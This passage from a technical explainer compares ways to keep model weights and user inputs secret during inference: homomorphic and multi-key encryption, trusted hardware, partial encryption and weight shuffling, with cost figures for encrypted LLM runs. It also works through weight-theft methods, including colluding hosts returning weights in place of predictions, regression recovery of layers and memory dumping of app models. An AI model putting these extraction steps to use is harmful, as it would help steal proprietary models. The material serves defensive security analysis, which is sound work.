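To test the method on a complete model, Jiang and colleagues trained a small network on unencrypted pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then encrypted its 17,220 weights. The network applies four sets of 49 weights to each of 64 overlapping windows of 7 × 7 pixels in a picture, which gives 256 numbers. It squares them, combines them into 64, squares those, and combines them into ten scores, one for each digit. Squaring replaces the ReLU function.

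The first layer needs no rotations because of how the model owner and the user arrange their numbers before encrypting. The user encrypts 64 pictures together. One ciphertext holds the top left pixel of every window in every picture, the next holds the neighbouring pixel, and so on for all 49 positions. The model owner copies each weight into all 4,096 slots of a separate ciphertext. The host then only has to multiply matching ciphertexts and add the products.

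The next layer requires four products of 64 × 64 matrices, which should take about 37 seconds. The model owner can rearrange and shift the weights before encrypting them, and upload all 64 shifted versions of each matrix. This cut the time to 20.79 seconds but increased the size of the encrypted model to 166 MB, more than 3,000 times the size of the same weights unencrypted.

The host took 28.59 seconds to process the 64 digits, or 0.45 seconds per digit. The network classified 98.1% of the test pictures correctly, the same as without encryption. A user with a single picture would wait just as long as one with 64, because empty slots take as much computation as full ones. CryptoNets, which left the weights readable, took 570 seconds per batch, but its batches were so large that it averaged only 0.07 seconds per picture.

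These timings come from early software and from weaker encryption than is now usual. Jiang and colleagues chose a security level of 80 bits so that their results could be compared with those of CryptoNets. At that level, the best known attack takes around 2⁸⁰ operations. In a 2019 revision of the paper, they report 0.6 seconds for the matrix product and 1.69 seconds for the 64 digits, and attribute the shorter times to a more recent implementation.

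### One key for both sides

The host can multiply the weights by the pixels only if both are encrypted under the same key, so whoever has the secret key can decrypt both. E2DM gives the secret key to a separate party, which Jiang and colleagues call the authority. The host sends the encrypted scores to the authority, which decrypts them, picks the highest and tells the user. The model owner and the user must trust the authority not to obtain the other ciphertexts from the host. If they can agree on such a party and it has enough computers, they could let it run the model unencrypted.

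If the user holds the key instead, nobody else needs to see the prediction. But the host has the encrypted weights and can send the user a copy, which the user can decrypt. The usual assumption of an honest-but-curious host does not rule this out, because the host can still carry out every computation correctly. The model owner therefore also has to assume that the host and user do not collude. A bank that runs a vendor's model itself is both host and user, so encrypting the weights under the bank's key does not hide them from the bank. The model owner would also have to encrypt the weights again for every new user, since users who shared a key could read each other's data.

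If the model owner holds the key, the weights are safe from this kind of collusion, but the user loses privacy. The owner sees every prediction it decrypts and can also read the inputs if the host passes on the user's ciphertexts. In the hospital's case, the company that made the model could then read the patient files.

Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference*, give the only secret key to a trusted execution environment on the host's machine, so they don't have to choose which party holds it. The model owner and the user first use attestation to check that the environment runs the right program. The environment then generates the keys and gives both of them the public key, which they use to encrypt the weights and the inputs. The unprotected part of the machine runs the encrypted model and passes the result to the trusted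 execution environment, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the user. Liu and Zhang left the heavy computation outside because common Intel processors had at most 128 MB of protected memory and the protected area could not make full use of graphics processors. They also extended E2DM's approach, which covered only one window-based layer, to networks with several such layers.

The user can also take over the host's work. In *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model owner keeps the key and sends the user a model in which only the most important neurons are encrypted. For each batch of inputs, the user computes the outputs of these neurons under encryption, multiplies them by a random value to hide them from the owner, and sends them to the owner for decryption. The user then removes the random value and runs the remaining layers on unencrypted numbers. Ren and colleagues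 report savings of up to 97% in time and memory. But the owner has to decrypt outputs for every batch, and the user can read most of the weights. The user also sees the decrypted outputs of individual neurons, which probably make it easier to reconstruct the missing weights than a final label would.

### A ciphertext with two secrets

Zama cites the difficulty of handling two keys as a reason to leave weights readable. Adriana López-Alt and colleagues had solved this problem in principle in 2012, when they proposed multi-key homomorphic encryption, which lets a host combine ciphertexts from parties who each made their own keys. Early versions were impractical, and several could encrypt only one bit in a large ciphertext. In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019) made the method work with ciphertexts that hold thousands of numbers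 and used it to run an encrypted network on an encrypted picture.

This small example leaves out the modulus, the scaling and the noise. It also reverses the order used in the earlier examples, so the number that carries the message comes first in each pair. The model owner's secret is s1 = 5 and the user's secret is s2 = 3. The owner encrypts the weight 2 as (−3, 1), because −3 + 1 × 5 = 2. The user encrypts the input 4 as (−2, 2), because −2 + 2 × 3 = 4.

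To combine them, the host writes both as triples, with a zero in the place of the key that a ciphertext does not use: (−3, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 2). A triple (c0, c1, c2) decrypts with the combined secret (1, s1, s2), as

c0 + c1 × s1 + c2 × s2.

Adding the two triples gives (−5, 1, 2), which decrypts to −5 + 5 + 6 = 6, the sum of 2 and 4. Multiplication is harder. The host has to multiply the two decryption formulas without knowing the secrets:

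(−3 + s1) × (−2 + 2 × s2) = 6 − 2 × s1 − 6 × s2 + 2 × s1 × s2.

Substituting the secrets gives 6 − 10 − 18 + 30 = 8, the correct product. But the result has four numbers, the last of which multiplies the cross term s1 × s2. If the host kept such terms, ciphertexts would grow with every multiplication. In a scheme with one key, the key holder prevents this growth by publishing an evaluation key for the squared secret. Here neither party can publish one for s1 × s2, because neither knows the other's secret.

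Chen and colleagues let the host assemble what it needs from numbers that each party publishes separately. Both parties use the same public random number a, say 4. The user publishes −a × s2 = −12. The owner picks a temporary secret r, say 2, and publishes r × a + s1 = 13, along with an encryption of r under its own key, (−13, 3).

The host can now replace the cross term, 2 × s1 × s2, whose value is 30. It adds 2 × 13 = 26 to the third number of the triple. On decryption the user's secret multiplies this number, which gives 78, or 48 too much. The host also multiplies 2 × (−12) = −24 by the owner's encryption of r, which gives (312, −72), and adds this to the first two numbers. That contributes 312 − 72 × 5 = −48 and removes the surplus. The complete triple is

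(6 + 312, −2 − 72, −6 + 26) = (318, −74, 20),

and it decrypts to 318 − 370 + 60 = 8.

In the real scheme, every published number contains noise to protect the secrets. Multiplying these numbers by the large numbers in ciphertexts would magnify the noise, so the host first splits the large numbers into small pieces, much as Zhou and Wornell's scheme splits a message into binary digits. Chen and colleagues must also assume that the owner can safely publish s1 encrypted under a key that depends on s1 itself. Bootstrapping requires the same kind of assumption.

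The parties can make their keys without knowing of each other, as long as they use the same a. The model owner encrypts the weights once, and the host can combine them with data from any user who joins later. In threshold encryption, a related method, all parties together create one public key, and each holds a share of the secret key. This is usually faster, but Wu, Sun and colleagues point out in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) that it fixes the participants in advance. The model owner would have to set up new keys and encrypt the weights again whenever the set of users changed.

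### Decrypting together

Nobody has both secrets, so the model owner and the user must decrypt the result together. In the example, the host sends (318, −74, 20) to both. The owner computes −74 × 5 = −370 and sends this partial decryption to the user. The user computes 20 × 3 = 60 and adds 318 − 370 + 60 to get the prediction, 8. The owner does not receive the user's part, so the owner cannot read the prediction.

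If the owner sent exactly −370, the user could divide it by −74 and get the owner's secret. The owner therefore adds fresh noise, larger than the noise in an ordinary ciphertext but small enough to keep the answer accurate. The parties scale up real messages before encrypting them, so the added noise is small by comparison. In Chen and colleagues' test, the encrypted and unencrypted results differed by less than one part in four billion, which left plenty of room for the extra noise.

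The test again used handwritten digits. The network processes each picture in windows of 4 × 4 pixels to produce 845 numbers, squares them, combines them into 64, squares those, and combines them into ten scores. It has about 54,800 weights, roughly three times as many as the network in E2DM, but the encrypted model takes up only 18.5 MB. The host took 1.8 seconds to process one digit on one processor core of a ThinkPad laptop with 32 GB of memory. The network classified about 98.4% of the test pictures correctly, the same as without encryption, and the security level was at least 128 bits.

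Chen and colleagues compare their 1.8 seconds with E2DM's 28.59 seconds. The comparison is fair for a user with one picture, but E2DM processed 64 pictures in that time, and its revised version processed 64 in 1.69 seconds. The additional key also cannot explain the improvement, because it slows the computation. With the same parameters as in the digit test, multiplying two ciphertexts took 59 milliseconds under one key, 165 under two and 1,845 under eight. Chen and colleagues give the single-key figure only for reference, but the increase from two keys to eight was measured with the same software and shows that the method suits one owner and one user better than a large group.

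### When the host and the user work together

The security argument assumes an honest-but-curious host. Chen and colleagues say they do not need to rule out collusion, because a host working with one party still cannot learn the other's private numbers from the ciphertexts. They base this on semantic security, which concerns an adversary who sees only ciphertexts and public keys. Joint decryption also gives the adversary the other party's partial decryption, and two papers from 2025 show how much this can reveal.

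Wu and colleagues found a leak in federated learning, in which many organisations each train a model on their own data and then add up the results. In the small example, the leak appears if the agreed computation is the sum of the weight and the input, (−5, 1, 2). The owner's partial decryption is 1 × 5 = 5. The host still has the owner's original ciphertext, (−3, 1), and can compute −3 + 5 = 2, which is the weight. The added noise doesn't prevent this because it has to be small enough to keep the message readable. Although the user could work out the weight from the sum anyway when there are only two parties, a sum over many parties should hide each contribution, and the partial decryptions reveal them one by one.

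A neural network multiplies as well as adds, and removing the cross terms changes the number that the owner multiplies by its secret, so an honest computation doesn't expose a stored weight in this direct way. Wu and colleagues fix the flaw by having each party supply an encrypted random number that masks its message during the computation and cancels out in the joint decryption. In their federated learning test, the fix less than doubled the running time and the amount of data sent.

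A malicious host can get the weights out of a neural network too. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the Silver Platter attack on the protocol of Chen and colleagues, in which the host returns encrypted weights in place of the prediction. The host disguises each weight by adding encryptions of zero, as in the one-key attack of the previous section, but now it adds one under each key. It writes the stored weight (−3, 1) as (−3, 1, 0) and adds (−20, 4, 0) for the owner and (−6, 0, 2) for the user, which gives (−29, 5, 2). The owner computes 5 × 5 = 25 and sends it to the user, who adds −29 and 2 × 3 = 6 to get the weight, 2. The owner cannot detect the substitution, because the result is also encrypted under the user's key and looks like any other.

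Packing many weights into each ciphertext makes the theft quick. The 54,800 weights in Chen and colleagues' digit network fit into 13 ciphertexts: four for the windows, eight for the middle layer and one for the last layer. A host and a user working together would need only 13 false predictions to obtain all the weights.

The prediction is the user's secret, so the owner should not see each result before helping to decrypt it. Sperling and Kulkarni propose hiding test inputs among the real ones. The user leaves some slots of the encrypted input empty, and the owner fills them with secret test inputs and shuffles all the slots before the host receives the ciphertext. The host computes the model on the real inputs and a similar function, invented by the owner, on the test inputs, without knowing which slots are which. The owner then checks the test answers with the user's help and releases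 its partial decryption of the prediction only if those answers are right. A host that returned weights in every slot would get the test answers wrong.

The owner can miss a theft if the host alters only slots that contain no test. For a model with 32,000 weights, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance that the protection fails, while it takes up 0.2% of the space for real inputs. The protection also adds work for the owner, which must prepare every query by computing on ciphertexts before the host can start.

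### Comparing the places for the key

The following table assumes that the host runs the computation correctly but may give copies of the ciphertexts to others. The model owner can always read the weights, so the second column lists only the other parties.

| Who holds the secret key | Who else can read the weights | Who can read the predictions | Who must be online for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
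| The user | The user, if the host passes on the encrypted weights | The user | Host and user |
| The model owner | Nobody | The model owner, and the user once told | Host and model owner |
| A separate authority, as in Jiang and colleagues | The authority, if the host passes on the encrypted weights | The authority, and the user once told | Host and authority |
| A trusted execution environment, as in Liu and Zhang | Nobody, while the hardware keeps the key secret | The user | Host, including its trusted execution environment |
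| The model owner, while the user runs the model, as in Ren and colleagues | The user, for the unencrypted part | The user | User and model owner |
| The model owner and the user, one key each, as in Chen and colleagues | Nobody | The user | Host, user and model owner |

Of the arrangements in the table, only separate keys keep the whole model from the user and the predictions from the owner without an outside authority or special hardware. However, the owner has to take part in every prediction. An owner who wants to upload the model and do nothing more would need one of the arrangements in which somebody else decrypts.

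If the host is malicious, several of the entries change. Liu and Zhang's trusted execution environment decrypts whatever result the host gives it and sends it to the user, and they describe no check that the result came from the model. A host working with the user could therefore submit the weights here too. In Ren and colleagues' system, a malicious user could act alone by sending the owner an encrypted weight in place of a neuron's output. The random value that normally protects the user's data would disguise the weight.

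### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on encrypted prediction still mostly leaves the weights readable. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) distinguishes multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one from multiplying two encrypted matrices, and notes that the weight matrices are unencrypted in private prediction with language models. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) also assumes that the server holds the weights. Faster methods for multiplying two encrypted matrices still help here, because language models also multiply together numbers derived from the user's text. A model owner who wants to encrypt the weights can use the same methods.

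Some newer systems encrypt both the model and the data. *Volley Revolver* (Chiang, 2025) extends an earlier method for running image classifiers without revealing the input or the weights. The earlier method, like the basic version of E2DM, depended on how many numbers fit into one ciphertext. Chiang spreads a high-resolution image over several ciphertexts and keeps neighbouring pixels in an order that suits the window-based layers.

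*Felid* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on encrypted data, training it further for a particular task. In the part of the model that assigns the final label, the host multiplies encrypted vectors by an encrypted weight matrix, using the same combination of slot-by-slot multiplications, additions and rotations as E2DM.

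## Language models on encrypted numbers: cost and compromises

Chen and colleagues ran a digit network with about 54,800 encrypted weights. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download, has eight billion weights. Researchers can now run it on encrypted text, and the fastest systems process a short prompt in under half a minute, but they leave the weights readable to the host.

In their survey *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 systems that run language models of up to eight billion weights under homomorphic encryption. Only a fifth of these systems run a standard model unchanged and keep the whole prompt encrypted. They estimate that encrypted runs take roughly 10,000 times as long as unencrypted ones, the same as Gentry's best-case estimate in 2022. They judge encrypted runs impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer.

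### What a prompt costs in 2026

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and produces the first token of its answer. Each further token takes another pass, called decoding. Most published times cover only the prefill.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures for Llama-3-8B, using software that automatically divides the work among several graphics processors. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only one graphics processor. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer prompt, but only the last part of it is secret. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares,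 2026) studies a much smaller model that processes DNA instead of text. In all four, the host can read the weights.

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Graphics processors | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000; eight | 85.3 s; 21.6 s for the prompt | Final internal values off by 0.035%; no task score |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s for the prompt | Perplexity 12.79 instead of 12.67, measured without encryption |
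| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090 | 85 s for the prompt, 33 s per output token | No loss in an unencrypted simulation |
| Galanopoulos and colleagues | DNAGPT, 0.1 billion weights | 103 tokens | One A100-class, plus the user's own processor | 6,683 s per classification | Same label as without encryption, on one input |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Fan and colleagues tested the approximations on only 1,016 tokens, and their paper has a placeholder where the encrypted run's perplexity should be. They do report that the encrypted model produced the expected next token in three repetitions of one test.

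You and colleagues also ran their system on one H100, where it took 94.5 seconds, about a quarter of Fan and colleagues' time. Eight processors are only about four times as fast as one because they have to exchange data and some steps must wait for others. Published timings go out of date quickly. *Cerium* (2025), another system for several processors, took 295 seconds for 128 tokens on eight H100s, according to Park and colleagues. You and colleagues later timed Cerium on one of the model's 32 blocks, also on eight H100s, and their result works out to about a minute for the whole model.

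At 33 seconds per token, decoding a 200-token answer would add almost two hours to the wait on eight graphics processors. Park and colleagues calculated both times by measuring one block and multiplying by 32. *Cachemir* (2026), a system designed for decoding, also estimates its total from the times of separate parts. Small differences between the systems' reported times are therefore weak evidence that one is faster.

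Park and colleagues can handle 4,096 tokens because each token in a language model depends only on the tokens before it. If the public part of the prompt comes first, the host can process it at normal speed and use encryption only for the last 128 tokens. A secret word at the beginning would affect everything after it, so the whole prompt would need encryption.

### Softmax, normalisation and activation functions

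Language models are transformers, networks that pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, attention lets a token collect information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Most of the work consists of multiplying by weight matrices, which suits homomorphic encryption, but three kinds of step are not polynomials:

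- Normalisation divides a token's numbers by their typical size, which requires a square root and a division.
- Softmax turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
- The activation function, SiLU in the Llama models, multiplies each number by its own sigmoid.

The systems in the table use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. The host has to replace the three kinds of step with polynomials or repeated approximations. Evaluating a polynomial of degree 128 takes eight sequential multiplications, and the ciphertext needs bootstrapping after a limited number of these. Greater accuracy or a wider range of inputs requires a higher degree.

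Ordinary software subtracts the largest score before computing softmax so the exponentials stay small. Finding the largest of many encrypted numbers takes too long, so Fan and colleagues subtract a fixed bound measured on sample texts. They then shrink the scores until a low-degree polynomial can approximate the exponential, and undo the shrinking by repeated squaring. This works because doubling all the scores has the same effect as squaring each softmax output and dividing by the sum of the squares.

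Dividing the scores 1.62 and 0 by 4 gives 0.405 and 0, whose exponentials are 1.5 and 1. Squaring these gives 2.25 and 1, and dividing by their total, 3.25, gives 0.692 and 0.308. Squaring again and dividing by their new total gives 0.835 and 0.165, the softmax of the original scores.

Each round requires dividing by an encrypted total, which takes far more complicated polynomials than the exponential does. In Fan and colleagues' tuned version, the degrees of the exponential polynomials in all 32 blocks total 279, while those for the divisions in softmax total 6,976.

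The time a step takes depends on how many numbers go through it as well as on the polynomial's degree. Each normalisation uses a polynomial with an average degree of over 200 but takes only about 0.01 seconds, because it needs only one value per token. SiLU applies to 14,336 numbers per token. With an average degree of 64, it took 0.36 seconds per block. Fan and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds by lowering the average degree to 23, which made it less accurate. To find out how much error the model could tolerate, they added random errors to an unencrypted copy and measured its perplexity.

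Extreme values are a bigger problem, since a single one forces the polynomial to cover a wide range for every token. Park and colleagues found inputs to normalisation as large as 2,244. Many of these arise when the model first processes certain special tokens, so they put a fixed, public prefix containing such tokens before the prompt and computed its effect in advance. This reduced the largest input to 7.65.

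They also rotate the coordinates in which the model stores its numbers. Rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which holds the same information with a smaller maximum. The model owner can build the rotation into the weights beforehand, so it adds no encrypted computation. All the ranges are still estimated from sample texts, so an unusual prompt could exceed them. Fan and colleagues add a 20% margin, which makes this less likely but raises the polynomial degrees.

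*ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nonlinear steps take more than 70% of decoding time. Decoding handles one token at a time, and a CKKS ciphertext with one useful number takes as long to process as a full one. In the paper's test, one softmax over 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds, mostly because of the division.

Yu and colleagues therefore move the division to TFHE, a scheme that looks up encrypted numbers one by one in a table of precomputed results. Softmax then took 22.2 seconds. Moving the exponentials as well would have increased the time to 57.9 seconds, because there are 1,024 of them. An ordinary table has about 2,048 entries, too few for a function as steep as 1/x near zero, so they use several tables and make them finest where the function is steepest. They report decoding 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*. Only the ratios are informative, since Park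 and colleagues' eight processors complete a whole decoding block in about one second.

### The price of encrypting the weights too

Multiplying a ciphertext pair by an unencrypted weight takes two products, one for each number. If the weight is also encrypted, it takes four, and the host must then use the evaluation key to remove the term with the squared secret. This removal is the slow step.

Even a system with readable weights has to multiply some encrypted numbers together, because attention multiplies numbers from one encrypted token by numbers from another. Fan and colleagues' timings for the first block allow a rough comparison with multiplication by readable weights. Multiplying 128 tokens by the block's weights took 5.32 seconds for about 28 billion multiplications, while the two matrix products in attention took 0.80 seconds for about 0.13 billion. On average, multiplying two encrypted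 numbers took about 30 times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by a readable weight.

If multiplying by encrypted weights were equally slow, those multiplications alone would take nearly three minutes per block and about an hour and a half for the whole model, compared with six minutes for the entire computation now. The true figure could be quite different, because large weight matrices fill ciphertexts differently from the small matrices in attention.

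Encrypting the weights would also increase storage. With *Cachemir*'s settings, a full-size ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 29 MB, so eight billion weights would need about 7 TB, compared with 16 GB unencrypted at the usual two bytes each. The host could use smaller ciphertexts for weights that go through few further multiplications, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory.

Encrypting the weights would reduce the time spent converting them into the scheme's format, because the model owner would do this once, before uploading them. When the weights are readable, the host has to convert them before multiplying by them. In the older method that Fan and colleagues improved on, conversion took 30 of the 41 seconds needed for a block's weight products. They reduced it to about one second by reusing converted weights.

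Encrypting the weights would also make Park and colleagues' shortcut for long prompts unusable. Multiplying a public token by an encrypted matrix produces an encrypted list of numbers, so the host would have to process all 4,096 tokens in encrypted form.

### A genomic model that leaves the hard steps to the user

The nonlinear steps are easy for anyone who has the secret key, so Galanopoulos and colleagues have the user compute them. In their scenario, the user has a human DNA sequence and an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and the host owns the model. The model, DNAGPT, is used to detect whether a stretch of 600 DNA letters contains a particular signal. Each token covers six letters, so the input is 100 tokens plus three that specify the task.

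The host performs the additions and multiplications on ciphertexts. When it reaches a nonlinear step, it sends the encrypted values to the user, who decrypts them, computes the exact function and encrypts the result. Re-encrypting also removes the accumulated noise, so the host never needs bootstrapping. Each of the 12 blocks requires 857 exchanges, and softmax accounts for 99.5% of the values exchanged. Between blocks, the user also decrypts and re-encrypts all 768 numbers for every token.

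One encrypted classification took 6,683 seconds (1.86 hours). This excludes network time because the host and user were simulated in one program on one machine. The host did 85.5% of the encrypted computation and the user 14.5%. The run needed about 10 GB of graphics memory, whereas a version that used polynomials instead of the user's help exceeded 80 GB while loading its keys. The encrypted and unencrypted models gave the same label, and their scores differed by less than one part in 100 million. Without encryption, DNAGPT classified 91.2% of 22,604 test sequences correctly, but Galanopoulos and colleagues ran only one of those sequences under encryption, once.

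The user's help does not seem necessary for a model of this size. In a test by You and colleagues, BERT-Base, a text model with roughly as many weights and the same number of blocks, took 24.6 seconds for 128 tokens on one A100, without any exchanges with the user. Galanopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their memory problem is specific to the software and settings they used.

Their design protects the DNA sequence but not the model, and they explicitly do not claim otherwise. The user sees the values before and after every nonlinear step, and between two such steps the host does little more than multiply by weights and add. The user can therefore recover the network one shallow piece at a time by regression, which fits coefficients to observed inputs and outputs.

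In the simplest case, a piece has two weights, v and w. If the user knows that the inputs (1, 2) gave 8 and that (2, 1) gave 7, then v + 2w = 8 and 2v + w = 7, so v = 2 and w = 3. Recovering the weights is much harder for someone who sees only the final label, because it depends on all 12 blocks and their nonlinear functions together.

DNAGPT's pieces are larger but not fundamentally different. Each number that a block adds to a token's list is a weighted sum of 12,288 quantities the user can see or work out, with 768 for each of the 12 parts of the attention step and 3,072 from the feed-forward network. The coefficients are the unknowns. Each of the 103 tokens in a prompt gives one equation, so about 120 prompts could be enough, and the same prompts would serve all 12 blocks. At 1.86 hours each, they would take a little over nine days. Some of the coefficients come from products of two weight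 matrices, but a copy works just as well with the products as with the separate matrices. Galanopoulos and colleagues did not try this attack, and a real one might need more prompts because the information from different tokens can overlap.

A model owner who distrusts the host could reverse the arrangement and do the nonlinear steps itself. The host would store encrypted weights and see only ciphertexts, and the owner would learn nothing new about the model. However, the owner would see the user's data and would have to take part in about 10,000 exchanges for each classification by a model the size of DNAGPT. The host would also have to multiply ciphertexts by each other, which is slower.

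### Encrypting part of the model

Encrypting fewer weights should reduce the computation needed, and Ren and colleagues encrypted only the most important neurons. In a language model, the reduction depends mainly on where the encrypted weights are. If the prompt is not secret, the host can run every block before the first encrypted one at normal speed. Every later block has to compute on encrypted results, even if its own weights are readable.

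Encrypting the end of the model therefore adds the least computation. If the owner encrypts only the last of Llama-3-8B's 32 blocks, the host avoids most of the encrypted computation. But the host then has the other 31 trained blocks unencrypted, and training a replacement for the last one takes far less data and computation than training a whole model.

Encrypting a block in the middle saves less, unless someone decrypts its output so the host can continue with readable numbers. The host then knows the block's inputs and outputs and can try to reconstruct the missing weights from them, much as DNAGPT's user could. Fitting a whole block is harder than fitting one of DNAGPT's shallow pieces because the block contains its own nonlinear steps, but the host can collect as many examples as it likes.

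Encryption works better when most of the model is already public. Many companies adapt an open model to their own data, and only the adaptation is secret. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, where A and B are narrow matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of width 16, the owner has to protect 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

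The host would compute Wx with the readable weights and B(Ax) with the encrypted ones, then add the results. The sum is encrypted, so from the first correction onwards the host has to handle softmax, normalisation and SiLU as it does for an encrypted prompt. But the large matrices stay readable, so most multiplications are of the faster kind. If the owner adapts two such matrices in every block, Fan and colleagues' timings suggest that the encrypted corrections would add around six seconds to their 366, not counting any extra bootstrapping.

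Hiding the adaptation from the host would therefore add little computing time if the owner already has to hide users' prompts. If the prompts don't need hiding, protecting the adaptation would turn a computation that normally takes a fraction of a second into one that takes minutes.

### Scrambling instead of encrypting

Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, propose to avoid the cost altogether. Their method, Equivariant Encryption, transforms the model once, before the owner uploads it, and transforms each input in a matching way. The host then runs the model as usual and returns a transformed answer, which the user converts back. For any supported operation F and any input p, the method has to satisfy

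decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p).

Changing the order of the numbers is one way to achieve this. In the two-weight lending model, the owner could store the weights 2 and 3 as (3, 2), and the user could send the input (4, 1) as (1, 4). The host computes 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11, the correct score. Activation functions still work because they treat each number separately. No step requires a polynomial approximation, bootstrapping or larger numbers.

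Buban and colleagues, of Nesa Research, claim that the host never sees readable queries or intermediate values, and that the method adds almost no delay. In their tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a run in one setting took 455.68 seconds with the method and 418.58 without it. In another setting, which processed 256 requests at a time, a run took 292.33 seconds with the method and 293.88 without it.

The paper also compares the transformed and original models' confidence in their answers. Agreement was 99.999% for Llama but only 92.4% and 88.4% for two smaller text models. The lower figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that accuracy matches unencrypted inference, since merely reordering the numbers should change almost nothing. The paper also describes the method as selective, with some operations left in plaintext, which does not fit well with the claim that the host sees nothing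 readable.

The security argument depends on the number of possible keys. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so an attacker who knows only that the token numbers have been shuffled faces 128,000! (128,000 factorial) possible orders. Buban and colleagues consider trying every order, sampling orders at random, and repeatedly swapping two tokens to see whether the text becomes more plausible. They conclude that such attacks remain difficult when the vocabulary is large.

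A large number of possible keys is a much weaker argument for security than the one behind homomorphic encryption. For schemes based on learning with errors, a long-studied problem, cryptographers prove that anyone who can tell two encrypted messages apart could also solve that problem. A large number of keys rules out only an exhaustive search. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers in newspapers by looking for the most common letters.

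A fixed shuffle of token numbers has the same weakness. Each token always gets the same replacement, so word frequencies and repeated phrases remain visible. The shuffle would fail the test for semantic security because an adversary who submits "yes yes" and "yes no" can tell which one the challenger encrypted by checking whether the two token numbers are equal.

When the original model is public, as Llama is, an attacker may not need to guess. The model contains a table with a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. If the transformation only reorders the tokens and the numbers within each list, the host can download the original model, sort every list in the original and transformed tables, and match lists that contain the same values. For example, a token whose list was (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) is still recognisable as (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). This reveals the whole token mapping before any user has sent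 a query.

A machine that receives only shuffled intermediate values from a later block can use a similar attack. It runs the original model on every possible first token, sorts the results and looks for a match with the values it received. After finding the first token, it does the same for the second, then for each later token. This takes at most 128,000 attempts per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens needs at most 12.8 million.

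Buban and colleagues do not give enough detail to determine whether these attacks succeed against Equivariant Encryption. A transformation that mixed the numbers together would defeat sorting, but it would also make SiLU hard to apply exactly, because the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If the model's owner has never published it, the host has no original to compare with and would have to rely on patterns in the text.

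A host can copy and use the model without undoing the scrambling, because the transformed weights are a complete, working model that runs at full speed. It needs only the conversion for inputs and answers, which every user must have. The host can get this by signing up as a user, and a bank that runs a vendor's model for its own use has it from the start.

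## Weights decrypted only inside verified hardware: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Unless the host computes on ciphertexts, someone has to decrypt the weights before each run, and a host that can get the key can copy the weights. This happens easily with models in phone apps, because the company sends the model to every customer's phone, making the customer both host and user.

### Encrypted models in phone apps

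*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored the model unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could get the weights.

For the encrypted models, the researchers wrote a tool that works while the app is running. An app normally decrypts the model into a block of memory, lets its machine-learning library load it, and then releases the block. The tool inserts code that copies each large block just before the app releases it. It then searches the copies for words found in most model files, such as "relu", and for blocks exactly the size of the encrypted file.

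Sun and colleagues triggered the model in 29 cases and recovered it in 18. Vendors sell the same model to many app makers, so recovering those 18 models affected 347 apps. One loan app encrypted each of its models, then encrypted the package containing them. The tool still captured the models because the app had to decrypt them fully before using them.

Later results are mixed. In *THEMIS* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on several apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some of the recovered models lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs needed to use them, and some apps used decryption functions the tool didn't recognise. These are limits of one simple tool and don't show that the phone's owner cannot reach the weights. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which the attacker intercepts the function that loads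 the model. Most machine-learning libraries are open source, so that function is relatively easy to find.

The newest count covers Apple's own system models instead of apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and software images, including copies of the same model for different devices. They found readable weights in 368 of them, about a third. After switching off a test device's protections, they also changed 16 bytes of one weight file, which reversed the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs. The system didn't detect the change. Weight files therefore need protection against alteration as well as reading.

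### Envelope encryption

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides both kinds of protection in a file format for language models. It uses envelope encryption, which here means encrypting each weight matrix with its own random key, using a fast symmetric cipher, and then encrypting, or "wrapping", those keys with a master key. The file stores the wrapped keys next to the encrypted matrices, so whoever has the master key can decrypt the weights.

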